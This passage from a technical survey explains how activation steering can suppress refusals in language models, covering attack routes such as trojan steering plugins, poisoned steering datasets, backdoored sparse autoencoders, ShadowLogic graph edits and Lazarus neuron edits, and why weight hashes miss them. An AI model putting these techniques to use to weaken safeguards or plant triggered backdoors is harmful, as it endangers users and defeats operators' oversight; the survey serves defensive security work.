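| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Within the Qwen family, the larger models started with lower attack success rates but generally changed more under a prompt attack. A vector's effect was hard to predict from its name. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and one for self-awareness made them comply more.

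An attacker can also make deliberate damage look accidental. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes poisoned examples that produce a vector for a harmless feature, such as bullet points, but the vector also suppresses refusals.

### Why refusals give way

Safety training leaves a measurable trace in the activations. The difference in means between harmful and harmless requests gives a refusal direction $r$. Adding it makes a model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less. Li, Fastowski and colleagues compared each steering vector $v$ with this direction using cosine similarity:

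$$\cos(v, r) = \frac{v \cdot r}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Under prefix injection, vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised the attack success rate, and vectors that pointed along it lowered the rate. In five of the six models, similarity to the refusal direction and attack success rate had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95, though each figure rests on a small set of vectors. The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

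To test whether overlap with the refusal direction caused the effect on safety, Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed that direction from each steering vector. The effect should have disappeared if the overlap fully explained it, but in most models it shrank by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the removed direction.

Korznikov and colleagues found even less of a link. The 30 most harmful features in their test were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.027. The two results are compatible if steering can defeat a refusal either by pushing directly against it or by disturbing the computation that leads to it. An operator who checks a vector only against the refusal direction will miss vectors that work in the second way.

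Why prompt attacks and steering reinforce each other is easier to explain. Xiong and colleagues describe a simple refusal mechanism as a threshold on a harmfulness score $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ is a fixed direction. Adding a vector $v$ at strength $s$ changes the score to:

$$w \cdot (h + s\,v) = w \cdot h + s\,(w \cdot v)$$

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 0, and a harmful request scores 5. If a prompt attack and steering each lower the score by 3, either one alone leaves it at 2, and the model still refuses. Together they bring it to −1, so the model does not refuse. This is a simplification, since real models have many layers and may have many such scores.

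The opening of the answer seems to matter most. Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models and found the biggest differences in the first few tokens, where a model usually starts either to apologize or to help. If it starts to help, it tends to continue.

### Graders, fluency and newer models

All these studies use software to decide whether an answer is harmful, but they count incoherent answers differently. Korznikov and colleagues treat them as safe, whereas Li, Fastowski and colleagues leave them out of the total. If 9 answers out of 100 are harmful and 10 are incoherent, the first method gives a success rate of 9% and the second gives 10%. The gap was usually small in practice, because almost all of the audit's test runs contained less than 5% incoherent answers.

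Korznikov and colleagues had people check 100 answers that the grader had marked as harmful, and 94 of them were. They did not report a similar check of answers marked as safe, so the grader may have missed some harmful ones. A harmful verdict also doesn't mean that the instructions in an answer would work, because none of the graders in these studies tests whether a scam would fool anyone or a program would run.

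The evidence on fluency is mixed. According to the audit, steering leaves general ability largely intact, typically changing test accuracy by less than 5 points. But Llama 2's accuracy on the general-knowledge test fell by as much as 8.5 points. Gemma scored 22% before any steering, below the 25% expected from guessing on the test's four-option questions, so its score could hardly reveal any damage. To avoid detection, an attacker has to find a vector and strength that change the target behaviour without such side effects, and those settings may not give the highest success rates.

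None of these results comes from the leading commercial models of 2026, mainly because outside researchers cannot alter the activations of a closed model, though its provider and some of the provider's staff can. The missing results therefore do not suggest that those models resist steering. Most of the tests use models with 3 to 14 billion weights, several of them from 2023 and 2024, when safety training was less developed. Among open models, larger size has not reliably protected against steering. The combined random vector strongly affected Llama 3.1 70B, among others.

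### Recovery during an answer

Some models can partly undo steering on their own. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B with features unrelated to the question it was answering. In one test, they steered it towards body positions while it worked on a mathematics problem. The model could drift off topic, then stop and return to the problem partway through its answer. The researchers link this to internal features that respond to off-topic text and trigger self-correction. They call the resistance endogenous because it arises in the model itself, whereas researchers have specifically trained other models to notice steering.

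This is evidence that a vector does not fully determine the rest of an answer. But McKenzie and colleagues tested only harmless, off-topic steering. They don't know whether the same features would counteract steering towards harmful content, or whether an attacker who knew about them could design a vector to avoid them. The protection may not carry over to the attacks in this section. A steered model that complies with a harmful request is still answering the question, so a mechanism that responds to off-topic text may have nothing to correct.

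## How an unauthorised steering vector reaches a running model

In most steering experiments, the attacker already controls the model's activations. An attacker targeting a real service first has to get a vector into the forward pass. The possible routes need different kinds of access and leave different traces, so an operator has to check each one separately.

### Steering support in serving software

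Providers usually run models on an inference engine, a program built to produce answers quickly and cheaply. vLLM is a popular open-source engine. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM plugin that lets operators read and change activations, which vLLM alone does not. The operator writes a configuration file that gives the layers to steer, the steering strength and the location of the vector. Ko and colleagues argue that providers need to adjust running models because taking one offline to retrain it would disrupt everyone who depends on it. The plugin can also pass activations to software that detects prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in text the model reads, so an operator who bans the plugin to prevent steering loses that defence.

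By default, the plugin builds steering into the engine's CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations. It can use forward hooks instead, but only when the engine runs without CUDA graphs. A defender who searches the running model for hooks could therefore miss the steering.

*EasySteer* (2025) describes software that wraps the layers of a vLLM model as it loads and can also change the scores a router uses to pick experts. llama.cpp, another open-source engine, needs no plugin. According to Debian's manual for the llama.cpp server, launch options can load steering vectors, which llama.cpp calls "control vectors", and set their strength.

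vLLM-Lens, a research plugin from a UK government code repository, registers itself with vLLM as soon as someone installs it. According to PyPI's *vLLM-Lens* page, users can then attach steering vectors to individual requests. Its developers say in a forum post, *vLLM-Lens*, that vLLM's plugin system isn't well documented, so operators may not know what a plugin can reach.

An operator therefore needs to know which steering tools are installed, who may use them, and which vectors the service is supposed to apply.

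### Altered serving code

An attacker who can change the serving code can add steering to a service that has never used it. The attacker needs write access to the server, to the system that builds its software, or to a package that the operator installs. The attack changes both the program files and the process that runs them. The attacker can write the vector's numbers into the code instead of storing them in a separate file.

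Operators can look for this by comparing the installed programs and packages with an approved list and by requiring a second person to review every change. Signed packages help with the comparison. For example, PyPI publishes file hashes for version 1.1.0 of vLLM-Lens and a signed record that links the package to a particular version of the public source code. An operator can use these to detect a substituted package, but not to tell which vectors someone later loads into the genuine one.

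An attacker who can write to the running process's memory may not need to change any program file. A file comparison would then find nothing, and the operator would have to inspect the process or check what it computes.

### Configuration and vector files

If a service already uses steering, the attacker can change a setting or a vector without changing the code. This requires write access only to where the operator stores the settings and vectors. A vector for gpt-oss-20b takes up less than 6 kilobytes at two bytes per number, compared with 12.8 GiB for the checkpoint. An even smaller change, reversing the sign of the strength setting, turns a vector that strengthens refusals into one that weakens them.

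The operator has to fingerprint both the configuration file and the vector file, because an attacker can overwrite the vector and keep its name, which leaves the configuration file unchanged. Logging the values the server loaded also helps, since someone could swap a file before the server starts and restore the original afterwards.

### Downloaded plugins

Operators can also install a bad vector themselves. Public sites already host ready-made vectors for popular open models. Yan and colleagues audited eight tools and libraries for using them, including vLLM-Lens, EasySteer and llama.cpp. They report that none provides digital signatures or hash checks, and that all let a plugin read and change any layer. Four can also run arbitrary code while loading a file, which would let an attacker do much more than steer the model.

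The audit is a useful warning, but operators should check the versions they run. It attributes the code execution to pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data. Yet it includes EasySteer among the four while listing EasySteer's formats as GGUF and JSON. It also reports no signatures for vLLM-Lens, although the released package has a signed record. Both can be true if the audit looked only at the vector files that users exchange.

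Yan and colleagues then built their trojan, the safety plugin that secretly promotes a brand. It contains two vectors and a small controller that reads the activation and chooses between them. The controller selects the brand vector for consumer questions and a vector that strengthens refusals for everything else.

They tested it on five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights and six brands, including Nike, Pepsi and Tesla. Their attack success rate is the share of neutral consumer questions for which the answer mentions the brand, so it isn't comparable with the rates for harmful requests in other studies. The brand columns below average their results over the six brands:

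| Model | Brand mentions, no plugin | Brand mentions, plugin | Refusals of unsafe requests, no plugin | Refusals of unsafe requests, plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% | 81% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 94% | 84% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36% | 77% | 92% | 96% |

The paper's headline success rate of 97.8% is for Coca-Cola on Llama 3.1 8B, which already mentioned the brand in 26.7% of its answers without the plugin. The average rise across all models and brands, from 33% to 82%, better represents the effect. Between 72% and 96% of the answers that mentioned the brand were positive. Yan and colleagues also designed the plugin to suppress competitors, but they don't report measuring whether it did.

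This plugin made every model refuse more unsafe requests, so an operator who tested only that advertised function would be pleased with it. But the controller has no neutral setting, so it also applies the refusal vector to questions about cooking or history. This could make the model refuse harmless requests, which users would notice. The paper does not report how often that happened.

Yan and colleagues say that their runtime defence reduces the attack success rate by 80%, but they give no results to support the figure. They also say that existing detection methods fail against the plugin, but their audit shows only that the eight tools lack such monitoring, not that it would fail if it were in place.

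### Interfaces that let customers steer

Some services let customers steer a model. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* lists Goodfire's paid service, which offers steering of two Llama models by their features. A company can build something similar from vLLM-Lens, which accepts vectors with each request, or from IBM's plugin, which lets a request override the values in the configuration file. Anyone with an account and permission to steer can change the activations without changing any files on the server.

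Customers who steer the answers they receive may get past refusals that the provider relies on. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that vectors for unrelated behaviours can weaken refusals, so customers can do this by accident.

The risk to other people comes from any application or gateway that can rewrite their requests on the way to the model. It could also attach a steering vector to a request, and the user would see only the answer. The model server receives the vector, so it can log the vector with the account that sent it and reject steering from accounts that don't need it. vLLM-Lens can steer one request without affecting others in the same batch, so checking other customers' answers won't reveal the steering.

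### Poisoned steering datasets

An attacker can also corrupt the examples that someone else will use to compute a vector. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (June 2026) tests this attack. The attacker publishes a bundle containing pairs of texts, the vector computed from them, a recommended strength and a certificate that lets users recompute the vector and confirm that it matches.

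The attack exploits the averaging behind a contrastive vector $d$. If the attacker's edits shift the activation of the $i$-th text by $\Delta_i^{+}$ in the set that has the property and by $\Delta_i^{-}$ in the set that lacks it, the new vector is:

$$\tilde{d} = d + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\Delta_i^{+} - \Delta_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs. The attacker uses software to choose edits that all push the vector against the refusal direction, so their effects add up instead of cancelling.

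The researchers tested four harmless properties: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lower case and using bold type. For each property, they used 20 pairs of texts on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which gave eight combinations. The software replaced between 4% and 6% of the tokens, about 120 in each dataset of 40 texts. Most replacements were near-synonyms, such as "concise" for "short" or "poetry" for "poem", but a few were odder, such as "receipt" for "recipe". The software did not change the instruction that defined the property, so a dataset for Spanish still contained the instruction to answer in Spanish.

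The poisoned vectors made the models fulfil 20% to 55% of harmful requests, depending on the combination. These figures are averages over three attack runs, each tested on 100 requests, and three AI judges decided by majority whether an answer was harmful. With vectors from the original texts at the same strength, the rate was below 11% in seven of the eight combinations. Poisoning raised the rate by 19 to 51 percentage points, with the largest increase for lower case on Llama, from 4% to 55%.

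The poisoned vectors also still produced their advertised properties. On harmless prompts, the share of answers with the promised property stayed within 7 percentage points of the original in six combinations and rose by 8 and 11 points in the other two. Lower case on Gemma was the only combination likely to make a user suspicious, because even the clean vector worked on just 14% of prompts. That vector was also the exception among the clean vectors in its attack success rate, which was 25% before any poisoning.

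### Why the certificate gives false comfort

A user who downloads the bundle and recomputes the vector from the texts will get exactly the published vector, because the attacker computed it from those same texts. The certificate proves that nobody changed the vector after that calculation, but it can't show that the texts can be trusted. The recomputed vector is therefore as harmful as the published one.

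Reading the texts doesn't help much either. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag harmful or manipulated entries. It flagged all 128 harmful prompts in a control set and none of the 320 clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned ones. Eleven of those 17 came from one prompt about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which the software had replaced "refrigerator" with words such as "bartender". An attacker could run the same check first and drop any texts it flagged. Users with a trusted original could compare the dataset with it word by word, but those who get the dataset from its first publisher have no original to compare.

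Testing the vector on harmful requests as well as harmless ones does help. A user can also repair the vector before loading it by removing the refusal direction from it. This closed an average of 82% of the gap between the attack success rates of poisoned and clean vectors. For example, if poisoning had raised the rate from 10% to 50%, the repair would lower it to about 17%. The promised property changed by at most 9 percentage points, so the repaired vectors remained useful.

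The repair works because the poisoned vectors pointed partly against refusal. Their cosine similarity with the reversed refusal direction was between 0.22 and 0.59, whereas the clean vectors were almost at right angles to it. An attacker who knows about the defence could try to keep the similarity low. The researchers tested this on only one of the eight combinations, lower case on Llama. When they limited the similarity to 0.10, the attack almost stopped working, with a success rate of 5.7% compared with 4.3% for the clean vector.

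The defence will probably work less well against other attacks, because steering can also weaken refusals without pushing directly against the refusal direction. A vector that promotes a brand doesn't need to affect refusals. The 82% result covers only one kind of poisoning on two small models, so an operator should still test the repaired vector.

### Backdoored sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns an activation into a list of features, most of them zero, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation. Researchers who only want to study a model can run the autoencoder alongside it. If they want to steer with features, they may insert it into the forward pass, where the decoder's output replaces the original activation. Whoever controls the decoder can then change the activations that later layers receive.

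*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, an October 2026 paper from Humboldt University in Berlin, tests a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a component. The researchers retrained only the autoencoder's decoder and left its encoder and the language model unchanged. The altered autoencoder therefore lists the same features as the original when given the same activation.

The researchers used a line that prints "Hello World" as a harmless stand-in for malicious code and made the models add it to programs. They tested the backdoor at every layer of three models on 139 programming tasks not used for training. Without the backdoor, the models never added the line.

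| Model | Median success across layers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4% | 84.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8% | 66.9% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 50.4% | 97.8% |

These rates include every case where the line appears in the text, even if the program is broken. When the researchers ran the programs, the line printed in a median of 90.6% of tasks for Gemma, 83.8% for Qwen and 70.1% for Llama.

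They also tried to make the backdoor depend on a trigger, so that the model would add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. At one early layer of Gemma, this worked on 98.6% of tasks, and the line never appeared for 2023. But across all layers, the median share of tasks with the right behaviour in both years was 9.0% for Gemma, 10.1% for Qwen and 14.0% for Llama. An attacker can test layers in advance and choose a good one, but Qwen's best layer reached only 38.1%.

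Standard quality tests might not reveal the change. At the nine layers where the researchers ran them, the error in rebuilding activations rose by at most 4.2%, and scores for editing features stayed close to the original. The exception was one Qwen layer, where a measure of how well the autoencoder preserves the model's predictions fell from 76.8% to 60.5%.

Even the unaltered autoencoders could considerably reduce the share of tasks a model solved. Llama solved 67.6% of the tasks by itself, but a median of only 20.1% with the original autoencoder and 33.8% with the backdoored one. Few operators would keep a component that causes such a loss in a coding service, so the Llama result is weak evidence about realistic deployments. The loss was usually smaller on the other two models.

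The way an operator installs the autoencoder also matters. In Anthropic's experiments with Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues added the reconstruction error back to the decoder's output. If $h$ is the activation and $D(z)$ is the decoder's output for the feature list $z$, that arrangement gives:

$$D(z) + \big(h - D(z)\big) = h$$

When nobody edits a feature, the decoder's output cancels out, and so would the effect of a backdoor inside it. This protection is incomplete because an edited feature would still pass through the altered decoder. The Humboldt researchers did not test this arrangement.

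They recommend that publishers sign autoencoder files and that users compare the combined system with the model alone and with a trusted autoencoder. Since a backdoor may respond to a trigger, the tests should also vary details that should not matter, such as dates and formatting. They did not test how well these measures work.

### ShadowLogic and the computation graph

Some deployments package a model as a computation graph, a file that lists the model's operations in order alongside its weights. ONNX is a common format. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) shows that an attacker can add steering operations to the graph without changing the learned weights. The attacker needs write access to the exported model or a way to distribute an altered copy. The serving software then applies the steering by running the graph, without a plugin or separate vector file.

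In the researchers' tests, a secret phrase in the prompt switched on a vector that suppresses refusals. On a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. Answers took 1.2% longer, or about 5 milliseconds on a baseline of 400 milliseconds. The researchers compared ordinary answers with the originals by eye and judged them indistinguishable, which is weaker evidence than a benchmark would have provided.

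Schulz and colleagues say that traditional model checksums are ineffective against this attack. That is true of a checksum over the weights alone, but any checksum that includes the graph would change. They recommend hashing the full graph and checking the hash against a public registry of trusted versions. Comparing the graph directly with a trusted version should also work, because the attack adds constants and conditional operations. The paper is inconsistent about how well the attack hides the conditional operations. Its introduction says the researchers disguised the condition as matrix multiplication, but its method section describes explicit "if" operations.

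ShadowLogic is the only attack here that alters the model's own file. Whether an integrity check notices depends on how much of that file it covers:

| Entry point | What changes | Does the checkpoint change? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered serving code | Program files, or only the memory of the running process | No |
| Configuration or vector file | A strength setting, a list of layers or the vector itself | No |
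| Trojan plugin | An add-on that the operator downloads and installs | No |
| Customer steering interface | The contents of a request, with no change to stored files | No |
| Poisoned steering dataset | The example texts and any vector computed from them | No |
| Backdoored sparse autoencoder | The decoder in the autoencoder's own file | No |
| Altered computation graph (ShadowLogic) | The operations listed in the exported model | The learned weights stay the same, but the file containing the graph changes |

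## Why hashing and comparing weights find nothing

The best-established integrity checks for AI models examine the weights. An operator can compare a checkpoint's hash with a trusted one, or subtract one model's weights from another's to find edits. These methods are good at finding altered weights, but they can't detect steering because a steered model has exactly the weights its developer released.

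### Hashing and signing a checkpoint

The developer fingerprints a checkpoint by running each of its files through a hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The developer then puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest and signs it with a private key. Without the signature, an attacker who replaced the weights could replace the hashes too. Whoever downloads the model checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If a hash differs, the file has changed since the developer signed the manifest.

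The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs a project that has made this procedure a standard for AI models. NVIDIA has adopted the standard for NGC, its catalogue of downloadable models, which shows whether each model has a signed version. Users can verify a model with a free program called model-signing. NVIDIA recommends that they also check the program's hash, which is sensible because a doctored verifier could approve a tampered model.

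Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains a "keyless" signing method, so called because signers don't need to keep a private key for years. A certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate linking a public key to the signer's identity, and a public log, Rekor, records the signature. The verifier checks the certificate and the log entry as well as the manifest, so someone who steals a signer's identity cannot use it without leaving a public record.

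These checks usually run before the model starts, and they don't cover later changes to the disk. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models, describes Modelwrap, a system that checks the files again whenever the server reads them. It uses dm-verity, a Linux feature that Android phones have used since 2013. Dm-verity divides the disk into blocks and hashes each one. It then groups the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats this until one root hash remains.

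This tree makes frequent checks practical. If each block holds 4 KiB of data or 128 hashes, a 12.8 GiB checkpoint has about 3.4 million blocks, but checking one of them against the root takes only five hash calculations. Tinfoil chose the method because weights, like operating system files, are large, need strong protection, and shouldn't be modified while the system runs. Steering doesn't modify the weights, so these checks don't detect it.

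### Why a stronger hash would not help

Let $W$ be the weights, $x$ the user's request and $v$ the steering vector, which is zero when nobody steers the model. The answer depends on all three, but the hash depends only on the weights:

$$\text{answer} = F(W, x, v), \qquad \text{hash} = H(W)$$

An attacker who changes $v$ changes the answer but not $W$, so $H(W)$ must stay the same. A longer or more secure hash would not help, because a secure hash makes it hard to find two different files with the same hash, and here there is only one file.

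The argument applies to every check whose only input is the weights, including subtracting a reference copy, scanning for unusual neurons and asking an AI system to inspect the checkpoint. Apart from any randomness in the check, the result must be the same whether or not someone is steering the model.

A matching hash is still useful to an operator whose chatbot has started to behave strangely. It rules out a swapped or edited checkpoint, so the operator can look for the cause in the rest of the serving stack. Customers of a hosted service usually can't check the hash themselves, because they never receive the files. If the provider publishes a hash, customers have to trust that it comes from the checkpoint used to answer their requests.

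### Files, memory and activations

A running model's weights are stored both on disk and in GPU memory. A file hash covers only the copy on disk, so an attacker may be able to alter the copy in memory without changing the hash.

Rowhammer attacks do this by accessing some memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. The Tom's Hardware forum thread *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that GPUHammer, a 2025 attack, cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% on an RTX A6000, a professional graphics card. Contributors recommended error-correcting memory, which can repair isolated flips.

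The operator could also catch such a change by hashing the weights in the processor's memory. Serving software often splits, rearranges or compresses the weights as it loads them, which makes the memory hash differ from the file hash even when nothing is wrong. The operator therefore needs a reference hash from a trusted server that loads the model in the same way. Even then, an attacker who controls the server being checked could make the checking program return the expected hash without reading the memory.

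Even an honest memory check would not reveal steering, which changes only the activations. To see a change there, the operator has to examine the activations themselves or their effects, for example by repeating the request in a reference run on trusted equipment:

| Change | Hash of files on disk | Hash of weights in memory | Activations compared with a reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the checkpoint before the server loads it | Differs | Differs | Differ |
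| Someone flips bits in the weights after loading | Matches | Differs | Differ if the request uses those weights |
| Someone steers the activations | Matches | Matches | Differ on the requests that the attacker steers |

The last column is harder to use than the other two. Hashes either match or they don't, but activations from two untampered servers can differ slightly because of rounding, so the operator has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

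### What weight comparison can find

A hash can show that a file has changed, but not where or by how much. This is a problem for anyone running a modified version of a public model. Fine-tuning changes the checkpoint's hash, and so does quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. The operator knows that the hash will differ from the original's and needs to know whether the changes are the expected ones. Weight comparison addresses this by subtracting the reference weights from the deployed ones:

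$$\Delta W = W_{\text{deployed}} - W_{\text{reference}}$$

An attack called Lazarus shows how little an attacker may need to change. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, aimed it at AI agents, which use a language model to run commands on a computer. The second block in each layer of a model contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed direction $w_n$ to the residual stream, multiplied by an amount $a_n(h)$ that depends on the input:

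$$\text{block}(h) = \sum_n a_n(h)\,w_n$$

Some neurons contribute almost nothing to a model's output on ordinary text. Lazarus rewrites a few of these neurons in the last layer so that they activate only when a trigger appears, such as a particular date. Together they then make the model write a short command that could download and run a larger program. The attacker needs write access to the weights but doesn't have to retrain the model.

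The researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B. The edited model predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions with the trigger and in none without it. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was 51.0% or 83.7%, depending on how many examples the researchers used to fit the edit. The paper overstates the result by calling the models "equally vulnerable". The rates come from recorded sessions, so agents acting freely may behave differently.

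Ordinary benchmarks would probably not expose the edit. Without the trigger, the edited Qwen model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, its average score for a single attempt fell by at most 4.2 percentage points.

Subtracting the original weights would expose a seven-neuron edit at once. Each edited neuron has three lists of weights, so only 21 lists in the model would differ. Zeng and colleagues advise websites that host models to compare every upload with the base model its publisher declares. They argue that fine-tuning and quantisation change the weights broadly, whereas planted neurons change a few lists by a lot. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that reliable detection requires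 the original weights. It also reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

The paper's detection methods had no original weights to compare with. The best detector, which looked for neurons with unusual weights, caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the edited checkpoints came from variants of one attack on three base models, so the detector may do worse on other edits.

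The researchers also asked two AI systems to inspect 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the edited checkpoints but reached no decision on 102 of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 96 of the clean checkpoints to be clean, but also 47 of the edited ones.

If the deployed model should be an exact copy of the original, comparing their weights will reveal any edit, because any difference is suspicious. An edit is harder to detect among the many changes of a genuine fine-tune. An attacker could try to make the edit look like those changes, and the experiments do not test this. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, similarly argues that catching experimental edits does not prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it.

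### Using the difference to watch a running model

Weight comparison can also guide monitoring during use. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start with a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. Their method, WeightWatch, breaks the difference between the two into ranked directions, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i\,v_i^{\top}$$

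Each $\sigma_i$ measures the size of one component of the change. That component responds to inputs along the direction $v_i$ and alters the layer's output along the direction $u_i$. The directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ tend to correspond to behaviours the model learned during fine-tuning.

WeightWatch takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model. As people use the model, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags an input if any token's similarity falls outside the range seen so far, then widens the range to include it.

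False alarms become rarer as the software processes more inputs. If $n$ normal inputs arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1 in $n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

The defender doesn't need examples of the trigger, which an attacker would keep secret. In nine set-ups with backdoored models, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of inputs containing a trigger the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of benign inputs. Results varied more on three models that other researchers had trained to forget certain topics, where it flagged 36.2% to 95.4% of questions about those topics. These are percentages of inputs, while the Lazarus figures are percentages of checkpoints,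 so the two aren't comparable.

For a steered copy of a released model, the calculation is short:

$$\Delta W = W - W = 0$$

Every entry of the weight difference is zero, so there is no edit to find. Its singular values $\sigma_i$ are also all zero, so no direction stands out for WeightWatch to monitor.

If the operator runs a legitimate fine-tune of some base model, however, the weight difference is not zero, and WeightWatch would monitor activations along the directions that fine-tuning introduced. A steering vector might push those activations out of their normal range, but only if it overlapped with one of the monitored directions. Even then, the warning would come from the activations, not the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tested behaviours that training had put into the weights, so their detection rates don't apply to this case.

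They also applied the decomposition directly to the weights, without subtracting a base model. This detected every triggered input on some models but did little better than chance on others.

### The same change as a weight edit

These checks miss steering only because it changes the model's activations, not its weights. In simple cases, an attacker could get exactly the same answers by editing the weights, and the checks would detect that edit.

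Suppose that one matrix produces the activation, so $h = Wx$, where $x$ is now the input to that matrix. As before, removing a fraction $a$ of the direction $d$ turns $h$ into $h' = h - a\,(h \cdot d)\,d$. The product $(h \cdot d)\,d$ is the same as $d\,(d^{\top}h)$, where $d^{\top}$ is $d$ written as a row. Replacing $h$ with $Wx$ gives:

$$h' = Wx - a\,d\,(d^{\top}W)\,x = (W + \Delta W)\,x, \qquad \Delta W = -a\,d\,(d^{\top}W)$$

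Adding $\Delta W$ to the stored weights therefore has the same effect on every input as removing $d$ from the activation during the run.

The toy model with the formal and informal words can show this in numbers. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, with $x = (2, 1)$, $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = 1$. The edit and the edited matrix are:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & -0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

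The first number of the output is $0.64 \times 2 - 0.48 \times 1 = 0.8$, and the second is $-0.48 \times 2 + 0.36 \times 1 = -0.6$. Steering gave the same result in the earlier example, when it removed $d$ from $(2, 1)$.

A user would get the same answer from the edit as from steering, but only the edit changes the matrix's stored numbers (all four of them) and therefore its hash.

Anyone who compares the matrices can also recover the direction the attacker used, because both columns of $\Delta W$ are multiples of $d$ (the first is $-0.6\,d$ and the second is $-0.8\,d$). WeightWatch's decomposition would return $d$ as the only component of the change. With steering, the same direction is in a vector file, in the serving code or in memory, so comparing weights doesn't find it.

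The other steering operations also have equivalent changes to the stored parameters. Adding $s\,d$ to the activation is the same as adding $s\,d$ to a layer's bias, a list of constants that some layers add to their output. Clamping combines this addition with removal.

The equivalence also holds in a real model. In *Shipping a Behaviour Change in 20 Kilobytes*, Suiche removed a refusal direction from a dense model (one without separate experts) in two ways. The first edited 126 matrices, one for each of the two blocks that write to the residual stream in each of 63 layers. The second left every matrix unchanged and removed the direction while the model ran. Both versions fulfilled 81.2% of the test requests.

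The equal rates are what the algebra predicts, but they don't prove that the two versions gave the same answer to every request. Suiche also warns that the figures depend on the prompts and on scoring software with known defects.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The derivation assumes that one matrix produces the activation. But the residual stream is a sum of contributions from many matrices, so editing one of them can leave much of the direction in place.

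Suppose an attention block adds $(2, 1)$ to a stream that already contains $(1, 2)$. The block's contribution has a dot product of 2.0 with $d$, and the existing stream has one of 2.2. Editing the attention matrix removes only the 2.0, while steering the combined stream removes all 4.2. Later blocks can also add the direction back, so anyone editing the weights has to change every matrix that adds it.

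Suiche removed the refusal direction at two different places in a 43-layer model with 256 experts per layer. Removing it from the output of the attention blocks left refusals at 34.0%, while removing it from the combined stream, in the same layers and at the same strength, left them at 3.8%. Both changes were made while the model was running, but the first is equivalent to editing the attention matrices. No edit to a single matrix can reproduce the second, because the model keeps several parallel streams and combines them at the end of each layer, so no single matrix produces the combined stream.

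Suiche estimates that approximating the effect of steering by editing weights would take about 11,000 edits, because each expert has its own output matrix. The result would be a new 157-gigabyte checkpoint, while the steering vector for one layer takes about 20 kilobytes. On models of this type, an attacker may therefore choose steering because it takes less work and storage and is more effective, even without any need to avoid a hash check.

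### Steering compiled into weights

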